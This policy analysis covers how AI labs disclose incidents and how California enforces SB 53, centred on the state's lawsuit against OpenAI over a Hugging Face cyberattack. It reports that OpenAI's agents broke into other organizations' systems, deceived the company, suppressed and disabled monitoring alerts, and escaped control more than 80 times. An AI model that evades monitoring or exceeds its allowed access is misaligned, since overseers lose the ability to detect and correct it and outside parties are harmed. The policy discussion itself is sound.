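It is impossible to tell from the published cases how many incidents remain unknown. OpenAI warned that its six reports were not a full account and did not measure how often its models misbehave. The earliest of the six events dates from October 2025, but OpenAI describes all six as behavior observed in the six months before publication. If that is literally true, nobody at the company noticed the October event until March 2026 at the earliest.

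The lack of a disclosure from a developer is also weak evidence that no incident has happened. In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers as companies that had not disclosed any such incident, and warned that this did not mean they had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Several companies disclosed incidents within days of OpenAI's disclosure, probably more because of new searches for incidents and public pressure than because incidents had suddenly increased.

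Two independent searches could, in principle, give an estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents in its logs, outsiders find 10, and five are on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the developer's 20. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there were about 40, of which about 15 are still unknown. But both sides find conspicuous incidents more easily, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low. The method would also need a complete list from the developer, which none of the three laws requires.

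## Enforcement against AI developers so far

As of late November 2026, no authority appears to have penalized an AI developer for a late or missing notification. Authorities have had few chances to do so. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission could not fine model providers before August. California has been able to seek penalties since January, but Cal OES decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack, but under older, more general laws.

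### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. It is the first suit by a state over the AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 other parties that the state may name later. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

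The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI allegedly removed protections from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

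The state makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** The state says OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

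Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI had to report anything.

Some of the alleged facts would still matter in a dispute about a deadline. For example, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent switches off the alert that would have revealed an incident, California's 15-day reporting period may never start.

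#### More than 80 losses of control

The state says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI may not have been required to report any of the 80 cases. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the state's summary of the cases mentions neither. If the figure is right, Cal OES could have received no reports at all while OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of times. The state learned the number only because the attorney general was investigating.

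#### The subpoenas

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. In the complaint, he says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms.

The state served its subpoena in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, but in October according to IBTimes UK. Both dates may be right, since the complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural.

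If the state's description is accurate, the state still lacks the evidence to prove that a notification was late. A message to an outside organization shows when OpenAI told someone about an incident, but not when its engineers first knew about it.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" in the statement, which was quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up its disclosure framework.

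Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. His statement conflicts with the state's account of the subpoenas, and a judge may have to compare what the state requested with what OpenAI supplied.

The complaint that OpenAI has been singled out is partly reasonable, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own agents. But it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

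### Why the state did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53, and neither of the two claims seeks SB 53's penalty. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to help prove its unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, including breaches of other laws. The penalty would still be the one in the Unfair Competition Law.

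The most likely reason is that no notification was due. Bonta could have disagreed with Cal OES about the threshold, but he would have had to persuade a court that the agents' deception of OpenAI met SB 53's definition, and the evidence for that is weak.

However, SB 53 also penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of a developer's published safety framework. The state similarly accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its internal policies. Perhaps these claims did not fit SB 53 either. A statement about the security of a test environment is not necessarily about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and a company's internal policies may go beyond its published framework.

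Bonta may also be waiting for more evidence, and he could ask to add an SB 53 claim later. Unless he does, other developers are unlikely to learn from the case what penalty they would face for a late notification.

### $2,500 or $1 million

The state is seeking a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's cap of $1 million is 400 times as high. How the court counts violations determines which law allows the larger total.

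| Violations | Unfair Competition Law, two defendants | SB 53 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| 80 | $400,000 | $80 million |
| 6,000 | $30 million | Unrealistic number of incidents |
| 1 million | $5 billion | Unrealistic number of incidents |

If the court counted each alleged loss of control once, $400,000 would be trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for each person who received it, and OpenAI has a great many users. Six thousand violations would cancel out the $30 million gain from delay in the earlier example. A court may choose a lower penalty per violation, so the largest figures are unlikely.

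That way of counting would not help much with a missing notification, because only Cal OES was due to receive it. The natural count is one violation. This matters most for smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 requires to report incidents but exempts from its penalties. If the attorney general used the Unfair Competition Law against a start-up that hid one incident, the penalty might be $2,500.

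### Court orders and surrendered profits

The state is also asking for injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. At a press conference, Bonta said he wanted the court to make OpenAI obey the law and test and develop its models safely. A company that disobeys an injunction risks being held in contempt of court.

An injunction could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties if it slowed the development of a new model. It could also fill gaps in the reporting rules for OpenAI alone, for example by requiring the company to tell the attorney general about every loss of control within a few days, whether or not anyone was hurt. General Motors accepted a similar duty when it settled a case over late defect reports and agreed to provide monthly lists of possible safety problems. The published accounts of California's suit do not mention a request for such an order.

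The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, a remedy called disgorgement. Unlike a fixed penalty, disgorgement grows with the company's gain, so a developer that made $30 million from a delay would in theory lose all of it.

Disgorgement alone still does not deter a company that expects to escape detection. If a delay earns $30 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is $3 million and the company keeps $27 million on average. Adding SB 53's maximum penalty raises the expected loss by only $100,000. To deter the delay, the court would have to take the profit and impose a $270 million penalty.

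The profit from the misconduct is also hard to calculate. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, so it had no sales of its own. The state might argue that unsafe testing saved OpenAI money or helped it release other models sooner, but OpenAI could dispute the amount.

### Other states and other complaints

Other attorneys general began questioning OpenAI before California sued. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent the company a letter dated 4 August, which several attorneys general signed. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about its oversight and safeguards.

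Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web (*Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). Such a list could help establish when the company knew about a problem, because each person on it could say what they reported and when. It could also make employees more reluctant to raise concerns if they expect a prosecutor to get their names. Dated reports with the names removed would provide much of the same evidence.

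The subpoena refers to OpenAI's blog post about the attack as it stood on 6 August and to Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August. Specifying the dates prevents disputes about the wording if either company later edits its page. Regulators could also cite safety frameworks and system cards by date, since developers often revise them.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. British Columbia has also sued over a school shooting. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The British Columbia suit is the closest of these cases to a dispute over a missing notification, but it concerns a warning about a user, whereas the frontier AI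 laws require reports about models.

#### The Midas Project's complaint

The best-known allegation of an SB 53 violation concerned safety measures rather than a deadline. In February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without extra safety measures that OpenAI's own framework required.

The dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough to need the extra measures. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule this out, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans.

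The Midas Project, an outside group, could make this complaint because it could compare a published framework with a published model. Outsiders cannot check confidential incident reports this way, so watchdogs are likely to bring the attorney general more complaints about frameworks than about deadlines. No public penalty appears to have followed from the complaint.

#### The nonprofit suit of 12 November

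Four days before California sued OpenAI, nonprofit groups sued five AI developers. The groups want to freeze the companies' models because of "catastrophic" risks, according to a headline in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

A court order to freeze a model would be much harsher than anything in the states' penalty clauses. But private groups cannot collect the penalties for late notifications. Their suit could still help an attorney general if it forced developers to hand over documents showing when they learned of an incident.

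### Federal, European and New York authorities

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating AI developers. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC cannot collect a penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it could act under that federal law if it found that a company had misled customers about its incidents.

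The European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act does not require it to announce its requests, so it may be asking about late notifications in private. A fine within the first few months was unlikely, given that the Irish regulator took nearly two years to fine Twitter. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end in mid-2028.

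New York cannot penalize developers for late or missing notifications that were due in 2026. A developer that determines on Friday 1 January 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred will have until Monday 4 January to report it. The state's new office should have someone reading reports that holiday weekend, so that none sits unopened the way OpenAI's Medicare warning did.

#### Could federal law replace the state rules?

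SB 53 became a "top target in Washington" as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. President Trump's AI Action Plan promises that "bureaucratic red tape" will not hold back the industry. Some AI companies also lobbied to overturn most state AI laws.

The state laws remained in place in November 2026. Newsom's panel was proposing changes to SB 53's reporting deadline, and the governor described California as filling a gap left by the lack of federal rules. But Congress could still override the state laws with a national standard. If it removed the states' reporting duties and left enforcement to a federal agency with few staff, developers might be less likely to face a penalty than they are now. A short federal deadline combined with audits and large fines would improve deterrence. The effect would also depend on whether states could still penalize developers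 for late or missing reports that had been due before the change.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In late August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

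A duty to monitor would remove the current law's incentive not to look for incidents, because failing to look would itself break the law. The legislature would also have to make these incidents reportable, because developers could otherwise monitor without telling the state what they found. OpenAI's published request does not mention a shorter deadline or a higher penalty.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, in which an agent retrieved non-public files. It might not cover the takeover of the German wiki, where agents filled a public site with posts.

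The Next Web's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed OpenAI's request because many policymakers still do not realize that a model can be dangerous before its release. But he found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* gives a more cautious account of OpenAI's record, reporting that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without expressly mentioning SB 53.

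Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested a more cynical motive, that OpenAI can advertise how capable its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized companies that complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". A monitoring duty would be just as useful whoever proposed it, even though these criticisms give reason to doubt OpenAI's motives.

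A more practical objection was that OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendments failed. On 3 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI's request, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of agent attacks.

### Newsom's November recommendations

Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, which he released on 18 November, include several changes that would affect late notifications. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them:

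- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.
- They would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Independent auditors would test AI models, and the state would license the auditors.

Expanding the list of incidents would probably matter more than shortening the deadline, because under the current definition no deadline applies to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The wider whistleblower protection would close the current gap in protection for contractors who test models.

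Shortening the deadline could backfire if "discovering" an incident remains undefined. In the factory example, if discovery means the confirmation on 20 March, the new 48-hour deadline would fall on 22 March, 18 days after the engineers found the logs. The shorter deadline would also give developers more reason to delay confirming an incident. California could prevent this by adopting New York's reasonable-belief test.

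Neither CalMatters nor Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions an increase in SB 53's $1 million penalty cap. If the cap stays the same, a developer that gains $30 million from a delay will still profit after paying the penalty. The faster deadline would mainly influence companies that already intend to obey the law.

#### Auditors and emergency shutdowns

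The auditors would have to give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Because the auditors would assess models continuously, they could notice a missing report sooner than they would with annual audits.

The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI labs. The experiment in Gujarat supports assigning auditors, but it also changed who paid them. The panel proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees, so AI companies in California would apparently keep paying their auditors.

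Under another recommendation, state officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply during the challenge unless a judge suspended it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate.

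A shutdown could cost a developer far more than SB 53's penalty, so the threat of one might encourage the developer to report a serious problem early and keep the state's trust. The threat could equally discourage reporting, because the report might provide the evidence for a shutdown. The state could reduce that risk by being more lenient with developers that report promptly. In any case, filing a confidential report three weeks late would rarely justify an emergency order.

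#### Support and objections

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants California to act sooner, through a special session or existing powers. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature adopts them.

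Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to some of the new proposals. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". If the legislature keeps SB 53's compute threshold, a smaller model could cause a serious incident that no one has to report, however short the deadline. Mission Local reports that his office has since said SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

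### Federal proposals

Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would together address two of the main problems with SB 53, its long deadline and its lack of a record-keeping rule.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. He expects a chance to pass one in early 2027, after the new Congress arrives. National rules would also address the concern that some companies won't slow down voluntarily. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever choose to.

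A uniform federal deadline would be simpler for companies that now face different rules in each state, but a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states require faster reports or impose higher penalties, although companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.
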